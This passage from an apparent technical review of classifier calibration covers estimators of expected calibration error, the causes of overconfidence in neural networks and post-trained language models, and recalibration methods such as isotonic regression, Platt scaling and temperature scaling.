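If 20 cases have a mean confidence of 0.9 and 16 are right, the squared gap is 0.01 and the correction is 0.0084, which leaves 0.0016. For the ten cases in three bins, the correction lowers the squared error from 0.0138 to −0.09. A true squared error can't be negative, so these data are best read as showing no detectable miscalibration. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the number of cases needed to estimate the error grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of in proportion to it, provided no bin is nearly empty. The correction doesn't recover errors that cancel inside a bin, and they offer only a heuristic version for the ordinary absolute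 ECE.

Kernel estimators smooth the calibration curve instead of binning the predictions, as medical researchers do with loess, and assume that the true curve is smooth. Of the methods that Roelofs and colleagues tested, a kernel method had the least bias for perfectly calibrated models but a very large bias for realistic ones. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) uses smoothing to obtain an upper bound on the calibration error that holds with high probability. This is more useful than an estimate to someone who has to certify that the error is small. The bound requires a limit on how much the calibration curve can move up and down, or on its first two derivatives.

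A hypothesis test checks whether a calibrated model could plausibly have produced the data. One way is to draw new outcomes many times from the model's own probabilities, calculate the ECE each time, and count how often the simulated ECE exceeds the measured one. Lane warns that tests based on the uncorrected estimate reject calibrated models too often and recommends the debiased version. A test that doesn't reject the model may have had too few cases to detect miscalibration.

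Bootstrap intervals show how much the measured calibration error would vary between samples. The analyst draws cases from the test set with replacement, recalculates the error, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The method assumes that the cases are independent and representative. It also does not correct bias in the estimate, so a narrow interval can surround the wrong value.

Another option is to replace ECE with the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor, which *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proposes. This is the smallest average change in the predictions that would make them calibrated. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, changing every prediction to 0.5 would make them calibrated, so the distance is at most 0.001 even though the true ECE is 0.499. The advantage, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains, is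 that moving the predictions by a small average amount can't change the distance by more than that amount, whereas it can make ECE jump.

The exact distance depends on the inputs as well as the predictions. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) describes a variant, the lower distance, that needs only the predictions and outcomes. A related measure, the smooth calibration error, is easier to calculate. It measures the strongest pattern in the errors among those that change gradually with the prediction, so it can't treat 0.499 and 0.501 very differently. According to *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026), estimating the smooth calibration error to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² cases. A small value on these measures doesn't mean that each stated probability matches its observed frequency, as the same example shows.

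### Measuring what recalibration could gain

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, measure miscalibration by how much recalibration could improve a model's score, as Dimitriadis and colleagues did for the rain forecasts in Niamey. The calibration error is the largest improvement that any map from the old probabilities to new ones could achieve. With the Brier score, it equals the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies.

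Their procedure splits the test set into five parts, fits a recalibration map on four of them, and measures the improvement on the fifth. It repeats this for each part and averages the results. No fitted map can beat the best possible one on average, so the estimate tends to be too low. The researchers replace negative estimates with zero, which weakens that guarantee slightly.

For the absolute ECE, the score changes with the original prediction. In the yes-or-no case, the improvement on a held-out case with prediction p and outcome y is y − p if the map raises the prediction and p − y if the map lowers it. If a map fitted on other data lowered all ten confidences in the ten-case example, the estimate would be the mean confidence minus the accuracy, 0.81 − 0.70 = 0.11. Only the direction in which the map moves each prediction matters, so even a crude map can work well. If the model is calibrated,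 the expected improvement is zero for every map, which removes the upward bias of binning.

No estimator of ECE from a finite sample can be unbiased in all cases. Berta and colleagues show this with a model that always predicts 0.5 for an event of unknown probability θ. The true ECE is |θ − 0.5|, which has a sharp corner at θ = 0.5. The average of any estimator based on n outcomes is a polynomial in θ, which is smooth, so it cannot equal the true ECE for every θ.

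To compare estimators, the researchers needed realistic classifiers with known calibration errors. They took predictions from eight types of model on 22 binary and 21 multiclass datasets, all tabular, with 915 to 10,177 test cases each. For each classifier, they used separate data to train another model, TabICLv2, to predict the outcome from the classifier's probabilities. They then treated TabICLv2's predicted probabilities as the true frequencies and drew three new sets of labels from them, so they knew each classifier's true calibration error on the new labels exactly.

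The table below gives some of the results from the paper's appendix for the absolute ECE of the 176 yes-or-no classifiers. The last column is the sum of all estimation errors divided by the sum of the true calibration errors.

| Estimator | Median ratio of estimate to truth | Share of estimates too high | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 34% |
| 15 equal-mass bins | 1.21 | 75% | 28% |
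| Kernel regression | 2.20 | 97% | 88% |
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% | 22% |

V-ECE was the most accurate of five estimators for multiclass classifiers, where binning the whole vector of probabilities is impractical. Its estimate was typically about 70% of the true error, while the kernel method's was more than twice the true error. The evidence for V-ECE is weaker for the squared error of yes-or-no classifiers. The main text reports that it beat the debiased estimator, but the appendix table shows no significant difference between them.

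Binning was better than V-ECE at ordering models from best to worst calibrated. In the yes-or-no datasets, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.79 for equal-width bins and 0.66 for V-ECE. Berta and colleagues explain that a bias shared by all the models doesn't change their order. This reasoning doesn't hold when the models' confidences differ as much as in the example with 0.7 and 0.99.

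The benchmark's "true" frequencies come from a fitted model and may be rougher than real ones. It also covers only tabular data, and many of the yes-or-no classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true ECE of 0.012.

### Comparing neighbours instead of filling bins

Chatterjee and Barber's measure, published in September 2026 and called rankECE, needs neither bins nor a fitted map. The analyst sorts the cases by predicted probability and finds each residual, the outcome minus the prediction. Each residual is then multiplied by the next one in the list, and the sum of the products is divided by the number of cases:

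rankECE = (1/n) Σ (y_i − p_i)(y_{i+1} − p_{i+1})

Two neighbours have almost the same predicted probability, so if predictions near that value are too high, both residuals tend to be negative and their product positive. If the model is calibrated, the residuals vary independently around zero and their products average out to zero. Squared residuals would not average out to zero, because the square of a chance error is still positive. For the ten cases, rankECE is −0.055, which again gives no sign of miscalibration.

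The rankECE measure estimates the squared calibration error and on average never exceeds it. The underestimate is small unless the gap between prediction and true frequency swings up and down many times. Chatterjee and Barber describe a case in which the true frequency alternates between 0.2 above and 0.2 below the prediction through 25 cycles, so the true squared error is 0.04. A ten-bin estimate would be at most 0.016 even with unlimited data, whereas rankECE averages at least 0.038 with 10,000 cases.

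If the number of bins grows in proportion to the test set, the measured calibration error doesn't shrink toward zero, even for a calibrated model. When such a model's predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, its expected squared calibration error with K bins and n test cases is about K/(6n). With about 20 cases in every bin, this stays near 0.008 no matter how large the test set becomes. A model whose every prediction was off by 0.09 would have a true squared calibration error of about the same size.

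In simulations with several shapes of calibration curve, rankECE approached the true value faster than binned estimates with four rules for choosing the number of bins. The researchers then tested four pretrained language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. Again, rankECE came closest overall, although ten fixed bins also did well for two of the models. The true calibration error was unknown in this experiment, so the reference value was a debiased binned estimate from 50,000 reviews. The method works only on predictions that can be put in a single order, so it can check confidence calibration or one class at a time, but not a whole vector of probabilities.

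### When the labels are wrong

All of these estimators assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. In medical imaging, the recorded outcome is often a person's judgement. Suppose an annotator marks 80% of positive cases as positive, but also 10% of negative cases. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 cases a probability of 0.9, 900 of them are positive. The annotator marks 720 of those as positive, along with 10 of the 100 negatives, so the observed frequency is 0.73. The model therefore appears overconfident by 0.17, and labelling more cases in the same way won't correct this.

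*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, from October 2026, corrects the labels before binning them. If the annotator marks a fraction a of true negatives and a fraction b of true positives as positive, each label A becomes (A − a)/(b − a). In the example, the corrected frequency is (0.73 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.90, which matches the prediction.

The rates a and b are usually unknown, but they can be estimated from the pattern of agreement among three or more annotators. With two annotators, the method also compares cases that the model scored high with cases it scored low. Both approaches assume that, given the true class, annotators make mistakes independently and at rates that don't vary with the model's score. Images that are hard for everyone would violate this. The correction also magnifies chance variation when an annotator is barely better than guessing, because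 b − a is then close to zero.

In a simulation with three annotators and 8,000 cases, the corrected ECE was off by about 0.004 on average for two miscalibrated models and by 0.013 for a perfectly calibrated one. Ordinary binning also has its largest error when the true ECE is zero. Simple majority voting did about as well as the correction for one of the miscalibrated models.

The researchers also used photographs that several people had labelled as one of ten objects, and reduced the task to animal or vehicle. When they recalibrated a model to match the average human label, its ECE against the average labels fell from 0.028 to 0.005, but its ECE against the reference labels got worse. When they recalibrated it to match corrected labels instead, the reverse happened. The corrected ECE rose and fell with the reference ECE, although nobody had verified that the annotators' errors met the assumptions.

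### What to ask of a reported ECE

Trust in a measured calibration error depends mostly on the number of test cases and how they are spread over the bins. Suppose a paper reports an ECE of 0.04 from 300 cases in fifteen equal-mass bins, with confidences near 0.9. Each bin holds only 20 cases, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average ECE of about 0.05 from sampling noise. A careful author would report that baseline, or a debiased estimate, beside the measured value.

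The reader also needs to know whether the bins have equal width or equal mass, and whether the result holds with a different number of bins. If ECE rises with finer bins on a large test set, even after correction for chance, errors in opposite directions were probably canceling out within the original bins.

Authors should also state which version of calibration they measured. An ECE for the predicted class can't be compared with one for all classes, nor can a mean absolute gap be compared with a mean squared one. Authors who report an interval should explain how they dealt with bias. If two models were tested on the same cases, the most useful interval is for the difference between their calibration errors, calculated by resampling the same cases for both.

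## Why can an accurate classifier be poorly calibrated?

Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest score, so scaling up all the logits raises confidence without changing any answers. Two classifiers can therefore give the same answers with very different confidence, usually because developers trained them differently.

### Why training keeps raising confidence

Developers usually train a neural network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the log loss on a set of training cases. Log loss is a proper score, so true probabilities should give the lowest loss on average. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) note that this guarantee assumes unlimited data. In practice it can fail because the network overfits, meaning that it fits its training cases better than new ones.

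Large networks often get nearly every training case right, so the confidence that matches their training accuracy is close to 1. For a yes-or-no case with logit z whose answer is "yes", the log loss is −ln σ(z), and its slope with respect to z is σ(z) − 1. This slope is negative for every z, so raising the logit lowers the loss even when the logit is already high.

Suppose a two-class network has the same confidence in every prediction, and classifies all its training cases correctly but only 80% of new ones.

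| Confidence | Log loss on training cases | Log loss on new cases | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.500 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.545 | 80% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.929 | 80% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.382 | 80% |

The training loss falls with each row of the table, although a confidence of 0.80 is best for new cases. A network that still gets some training cases wrong is less able to reduce its training loss by inflating its confidence, because every confident mistake adds a large loss.

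### The 2017 experiments

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported that this was no longer true of the larger networks of 2017. Its main comparison was between LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, and a 110-layer ResNet, both tested on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

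| Network | Error | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 44.9% | 0.049 | 1.66 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 27.8% | 0.165 | 1.50 |

The ResNet made far fewer mistakes but had more than three times the calibration error. If it was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was about 89%, while its accuracy was 72%. With 10,000 test images in fifteen bins, chance can't explain a gap that large. But the ResNet had the lower log loss, so its probabilities were the better forecasts overall. Most of the other image and text classifiers in the study had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10.

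To look for causes, the researchers changed one feature of a network at a time. They varied the number of layers in a ResNet with 64 filters (small pattern detectors) per layer, and then the number of filters per layer in a 14-layer ResNet. Adding layers or filters could reduce classification error, but it substantially increased ECE. Even the smallest networks were somewhat miscalibrated.

Batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range during training, also slightly improved the accuracy of a six-layer network but made its calibration worse. This happened whether the learning rate (the size of each training step) was high or low.

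Weight decay, by contrast, improved calibration. It adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss, which discourages very large logits. Developers had been using less of it, partly because batch normalisation seemed to make it unnecessary. In a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving well beyond the amount of weight decay that gave the best accuracy, so choosing the amount by accuracy alone would have left the network less well calibrated than it could have been.

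The researchers also followed a 110-layer ResNet through training. After 250 passes through the training data they cut the learning rate, and test error and test log loss immediately dropped. Test log loss then began to rise while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. The network's probabilities were overfitting even as its answers improved. A developer who kept the version with the lowest error would therefore have kept an overconfident one.

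The researchers write that they "cannot claim causality". Because they changed one feature at a time, their evidence is stronger than a comparison of unrelated networks, but it doesn't show how each feature produces its effect. Batch normalisation speeds up training, for example, so it might inflate confidence by giving a network more time to train after it has got nearly everything right.

Overfitting is still the usual explanation. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reviews many attempts to prevent overconfidence during training, such as stopping early or penalising confident outputs. It finds conflicting reports on whether these methods work, and notes that changing the training can reduce accuracy.

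### Newer image classifiers

The 2017 results suggested that calibration would get worse as networks became larger and more accurate. Minderer and colleagues tested this on 180 image classifiers from 16 families, including types that didn't exist in 2017. On ImageNet, a standard test with photographs in 1,000 classes, some of the most accurate classifiers were also among the best calibrated. They included the Vision Transformer (ViT), which treats an image as a sequence of patches, and MLP-Mixer. Neither uses the sliding filters of a convolutional network such as ResNet.

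Within most families, larger models were more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. Size couldn't explain the differences between families, though. At any given accuracy, ViT models were better calibrated than BiT models, which are based on ResNet.

The amount of pretraining data (the images a network learns from before its final training on the task) didn't explain the differences either. After temperature scaling to remove simple over- or underconfidence, one BiT model had an ECE of 0.0185 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Longer pretraining made BiT models more accurate but worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture plays an important part, but describe this as speculation.

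More recent networks can be underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image classifiers with three older ones. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, was right on 86.2% of ImageNet photographs and had an ECE of 0.094. ViT was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. The more accurate model was again the worse calibrated, this time because it was underconfident.

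The study didn't isolate the cause, but Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data and newer training methods as candidates. Label smoothing, a common remedy for overconfidence, is a training method that could make a classifier underconfident. It lowers the training target for the correct class from 1 to, say, 0.9. A network that learns this target exactly will have a confidence of 0.9 even on a kind of image that it gets right 95% of the time.

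The trade-off between accuracy and calibration on ImageNet disappeared when the researchers adapted four of the architectures to medical images, using datasets of 780 to about 109,000 images. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. A developer therefore can't infer a model's calibration from its age, size or accuracy, or from its results on another dataset.

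### Class weighting and resampling

A classifier can also be miscalibrated without overfitting if its developer rebalances the classes during training. If only 5% of patients have a disease, a classifier can reach 95% accuracy by always predicting "healthy". To prevent this, developers often duplicate the positive cases, discard some of the negatives, or give each positive a larger weight in the loss. The model then learns probabilities for a population in which the disease is much more common than it really is.

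Suppose a model is calibrated for its training data, half of which are positive. Among 100 cases from that mixture with a predicted probability of 0.70, 70 are positive and 30 are negative. The real population has 19 negatives for every positive, instead of one, so the same 70 positives would be accompanied by 30 × 19 = 570 negatives with the same prediction. The true probability for these cases is 70/(70 + 570), or about 0.11.

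The general correction follows from Bayes' rule, by which the odds of disease are the odds before seeing the patient's data multiplied by the strength of the evidence in those data. Resampling changes only the first factor. Write p for the model's probability, τ for the share of positives in training, π for the true share and q for the corrected probability. Then

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × [π/(1 − π)] / [τ/(1 − τ)]

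In the example, the right-hand side is 2.33 × (0.05/0.95)/1 = 0.123, so q = 0.123/1.123 = 0.11. The formula assumes that sick and healthy patients each resemble their counterparts in the training data, and that only their proportions differ. It is not exact if the developer added synthetic positives, since these may not resemble real ones.

The correction subtracts the same number, here ln 19 ≈ 2.94, from the logit of every prediction. This keeps patients in the same order by risk but changes their order by uncertainty. A prediction of 0.95 looks nearly certain but becomes 0.50, the most uncertain value possible, while a prediction of 0.50 becomes 0.05.

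In *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children*, Büyükçelebi, Açak and colleagues (2026) trained models on data from Turkish schoolchildren, 16.2% of whom reported leg or foot pain, and used class weights to offset the imbalance. Their main model, a collection of decision trees, ranked a random child with pain above a random child without pain 96% of the time. But its calibration intercept was −0.98, so the predicted risks were much too high.

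Logistic regression ranked the children equally well and had an intercept of −1.28. With that shift, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of about 22%. If the weights had balanced the classes exactly, Bayes' rule would predict an intercept of −1.64, a somewhat larger shift in the same direction. The slope for logistic regression was 0.94, so adding one constant to every logit would correct most of the error. The tree model's slope was 0.75, which means its predictions were also too extreme, and a shift can't correct that.

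Class weighting can still lead to good decisions. With balanced training and a true rate of 5%, a threshold of 0.5 on the model's output corresponds to a threshold of 0.05 on the true probability, which is the right threshold if missing a case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The harm comes when someone reads the output as the patient's risk, because the output overstates it.

### Language models before and after post-training

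A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, by assigning a probability to every candidate. To use the model as a classifier, a researcher can present a question with options A to D and compare the probabilities of those four letters. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog et al., 2026) describes the standard method, which applies softmax to the logits of the candidate letters only. Alternatively, the researcher can ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage.

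A base model has only learned to predict text, and its token probabilities are often well calibrated. Developers turn base models into assistants through post-training. This includes instruction tuning on example answers and often reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) became a standard reference for the finding that post-training damages calibration.

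Even so, GPT-4 was better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on one medical test. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, they were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, to compare base and instruction-tuned versions of six models whose weights are public. The tuned versions answered in the usual chat format. The table shows four of the six models, with parameter counts in billions (B).

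| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |

Accuracy improved in every case, but calibration got worse. The smallest model's ECE of 0.42 is about what a classifier would get if it were certain of every answer and right 58% of the time. Running the tuned models without the chat format separated the format's effect from that of the tuning. Averaged over all six models, tuning raised ECE by 0.13, and the chat format added less than 0.03.

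### Why post-training has this effect

Base models learn by minimising log loss, just as the overconfident image classifiers did. But no model predicts nearly every next word correctly, so complete certainty doesn't lower the training loss in the same way. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why base models end up calibrated. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its log loss by moving some probability away from its preferred answer on all of them. The paper proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. It then assumes that long training finds the adjustments that are easy for the model to learn, which is plausible but only partly proven.

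Reinforcement learning removes this pressure towards true probabilities. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right, another has a 40% chance, and the model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives the two answers in those proportions, its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it always gives the first answer, its average reward is 0.60. The average reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the first answer, even though that answer is wrong 40% of the time.

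Many benchmarks create a similar incentive. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that they usually give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. Training with human feedback (RLHF) can add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues, who found that the models used to score answers during this training often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are right.

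To test their theory, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions with open-ended answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly, including very small ones, were nearly always well calibrated. Many post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

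The most direct evidence comes from three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The base version and a version tuned on example answers, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than the third, which was significantly miscalibrated. The third version had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones and doesn't use a proper score. This suggests that the training objective affects calibration more than instruction tuning as such, though the evidence comes from only one family of models.

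Reasoning step by step before answering also disrupted calibration, even in base models. On grade-school mathematics problems, the most common of a base model's 50 answers was almost always right, but often well under 100% of the samples agreed with it, so the model was underconfident. This is consistent with the theory, which applies only when a model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. On a hard problem, it usually can't.

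A model's confidence may also depend more on how a question is worded than on the question itself. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrases of the same questions. The base version was well calibrated on individual paraphrases, while the chat version's answers varied more with the wording.

### What models state about their own confidence

Users of commercial models often can't see token probabilities, so they have to rely on stated confidence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports a finding that models trained with RLHF can state confidence that is more reliable than their token probabilities. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated percentages were much worse calibrated than a method based on token probabilities. They asked each model about all four answer options, including the three wrong ones.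 For the tuned Qwen3 (30B), the ECE was 0.68 for stated percentages and 0.19 when they asked whether the option was correct and used the probability of "true".

These findings need not conflict. A model that gave every option a probability of 1 of being right would have an ECE of about 0.75 on the four-option test, because only a quarter of the options are right. A user normally asks only about the answer the model chose, which is right much more often.

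A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whose answer it appears to be. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same option either as the model's own answer or as the user's suggestion, the models were more confident in their "own" answer. The average difference was between 0.16 and 0.27, depending on how they measured confidence.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

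Much stronger models can still be overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September audit of AI agents that answer questions, asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated its confidence at 90 or more on 123 answers, averaging 98.5, but only 82.9% were right. That gap is almost 16 percentage points, while chance variation in a sample of that size is about three or four. Nearly all of the model's answers fell in this top range, whereas Fable 5 spread its ratings more.

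Newer models seem to make decisions that better match their stated confidence. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models did this better than an earlier group that included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. But a model can act consistently on a stated confidence of 98% and still be right only 83% of the time.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models had better Brier scores than smaller ones of the same generation, but that newer models didn't always beat older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models from the previous Gemini generation. *ConfidenceBench* treats these scores as measures of calibration, although a Brier score doesn't measure only calibration. Flash-Lite is still poorly calibrated, because the uncertainty term in the yes-or-no form of the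 score can't exceed 0.25, so a score of 0.367 requires a miscalibration term of at least 0.117.

The same benchmark included questions whose answers the models could not know. On these questions, the high-performing models tended to state a confidence of 25%, the level reserved for "I don't know", even though they guessed correctly far more than 25% of the time.

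## How are miscalibrated probabilities corrected?

Developers usually correct miscalibrated probabilities by recalibration, which adjusts a trained classifier's outputs without changing the classifier. They run the classifier on held-out cases, compare its probabilities with the outcomes, and fit a function that converts the original probabilities into better-calibrated ones. They can also change the training or average several networks, but both take more computation.

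### Why the data must be held out

Fitting the map to the training cases would make overconfidence worse, because large networks get nearly all of those cases right. Developers therefore fit it to a calibration set kept out of training, often the validation data they already use to choose settings, and check the result on separate test data. For the CIFAR-100 photographs, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* used 5,000 images to fit the map and 10,000 to test it.

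Calibration sets are usually small, so the developer has to choose how flexible the map should be. A map with one fitted number may miss part of the error, while a map with thousands may fit chance patterns in the calibration set. No map can add information, because two cases with the same original output always get the same new output. Recalibration can therefore reduce the reliability term of the Brier score but can't increase resolution. It reduces resolution if it merges outputs that had different observed frequencies.

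### Histogram binning

Zadrozny and Elkan proposed histogram binning in 2001. The developer sorts the calibration cases into M bins by predicted probability, usually with equal numbers in each, and finds the share ȳ_m of bin m in which the event happened. That share replaces every prediction in the bin:

g(p) = ȳ_m for every p in bin m

With the three bins used earlier for the ten cases, the five most confident predictions would all become 0.8, the next three 0.67 and the last two 0.5.

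The method fits M numbers, one per bin, using only the cases in that bin. A frequency ȳ estimated from n cases has a standard error of √(ȳ(1 − ȳ)/n), which is 0.04 when ȳ = 0.8 and n = 100. Ten bins therefore need about 1,000 calibration cases to reach even that precision.

### Isotonic regression

In 2002 the same two researchers proposed isotonic regression for calibration, in which the data determine the bins. It finds the non-decreasing map g that minimises the squared error Σ(y_i − g(p_i))². The standard algorithm sorts the cases by probability and treats each outcome as its own block. It then merges any two neighbouring blocks where the first has a higher average than the second, using their joint average, until no such pair remains.

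The outcomes of the ten cases, from least to most confident, are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means right. Each of the two later mistakes has to be merged with the right answers just before it.

| Cases | Original confidence | Outcomes | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | wrong | 0 |
| 9, 8, 7 | 0.57, 0.72, 0.75 | right, right, wrong | 2/3 |
| 6, 5, 4, 3 | 0.78, 0.91, 0.93, 0.95 | right, right, right, wrong | 3/4 |
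| 2, 1 | 0.97, 0.99 | right, right | 1 |

On these ten cases the ECE is now 0, and the Brier score has dropped from 0.207 to 0.142. Neither number is evidence of better calibration, because the algorithm used the same outcomes to fit the map. The value 0 comes from one case and the value 1 from two. If a later prediction with confidence 0.53 turns out to be right, its log loss will be infinite. The map also creates ties. Case 3, a mistake, now has the same confidence as three right answers, which affects how well confidence ranks errors.

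Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that keeps the predictions in order, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that this flexibility makes it more prone to overfitting. Centred isotonic regression removes most of the ties by joining the middles of the blocks with straight lines. In the example, it maps 0.78 to 0.71 and 0.95 to 0.91, whereas ordinary isotonic regression maps both to 0.75.

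Venn-Abers prediction deals with the extreme values by fitting isotonic regression twice for each new case, once as if the outcome were 0 and once as if it were 1. For a new prediction with confidence 0.54, added to the ten cases, the two fits give p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.75. This interval is wide because there are only ten cases. The usual formula for combining the two values, p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), gives 0.43.

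*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. In 832 of them, which used classical models on two-class tabular data, isotonic regression raised log loss by 0.16 on average, though with a wide margin of error. Venn-Abers prediction lowered it by 0.016.

### Platt scaling

Platt (1999) wanted probabilities from support vector machines, classifiers whose raw scores aren't probabilities. His method fits a sigmoid curve with two numbers, a and b, chosen to minimise log loss on the calibration set. Applied to a classifier that already gives probabilities, it is

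g(p) = σ(a + b·logit(p))

Medical statisticians fit this same regression to measure the calibration slope, whereas Platt scaling uses it to correct the predictions. Estimating its two numbers takes far less data than fitting a flexible curve, but they can describe only a shift and a stretch.

Some software, including scikit-learn, puts the probability p itself into the Platt scaling formula instead of its logit, which works less well. In 13 two-class image experiments, Berta and colleagues found that Platt scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.034 with logits but only 0.011 with probabilities.

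### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one fitted number, the temperature T:

p_k = exp(z_k/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

Suppose a two-class network gives logits of 3 and 0. At a temperature of 1, its confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−3)) = 0.95. At a temperature of 2, the gap between the logits shrinks to 1.5 and confidence falls to 0.82. Temperatures below 1 raise confidence. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

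The fit is simple because log loss has no misleading local minimum. With β = 1/T, the log loss of a case whose true class is y is

−β·z_y + ln(exp(β·z₁) + … + exp(β·z_K))

The slope of the log loss with respect to β is Σ p_k·z_k − z_y, the average logit under the current probabilities minus the logit of the true class. The second derivative is the variance of the logits under those probabilities, which can't be negative, so the loss curve never bends downwards. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that at the minimum, the actual log loss equals the log loss expected if the new probabilities were correct.

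If the ten cases come from a two-class problem, the fitted temperature is about 2.1. Mean confidence falls from 0.81 to 0.70, in line with accuracy, and log loss falls from 0.648 to 0.571. The highest confidence drops from 0.99 to 0.90. Unlike the isotonic fit, temperature scaling produces no zeros, ones or new ties. With only ten cases, an improvement of this size could easily be due to chance.

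Fitting a temperature fails if the calibration set contains no mistakes, because log loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, which would make every prediction certain. A classifier that is right 90% of the time will get all 20 cases in a calibration set right about one time in eight. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a little smoothing to the fit.

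Language models also have a temperature setting, which controls how varied the generated text is. It applies the same operation to the logits, but people usually set it by hand instead of fitting it to labelled cases.

### Vector and matrix scaling

With more than two classes, one temperature may not suit all of them. Vector scaling gives each class's logit its own multiplier and shift. Matrix scaling makes each new logit depend on all the old ones, so it can, for example, lower the logit for "cat" when the logit for "dog" is high. Both are fitted by minimising log loss on the calibration set.

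| Method | New logits | Fitted numbers for K classes | For 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z_k/T | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | a_k·z_k + b_k | 2K | 200 |
| Matrix scaling | Wz + b | K(K + 1) | 10,100 |

Matrix scaling replaces a classifier's logits z with Wz + b, where the matrix W and the vector b are fitted to held-out data. On CIFAR-100, this means fitting 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images. Matrix scaling and vector scaling, which restricts W to a diagonal matrix, can also change the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only method of the form Wz + b that never changes it.

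Histogram binning and isotonic regression handle several classes by fitting one map per class and then dividing the results by their sum. This works poorly when there are many classes. If each of 1,000 classes occurs in 0.1% of cases, and the bin with the highest predictions for a class holds 10% of cases, that class can make up at most 1% of the bin. Predictions of 0.99 and 0.05 for the class may then both become 0.01.

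### The 2017 comparison

The comparison in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* popularized temperature scaling. Cox had used the same one-number adjustment in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. The table gives the ECE, in percent, for four of the study's 19 combinations of network and dataset. The last two columns are for classifiers of car photographs and Reuters news articles.

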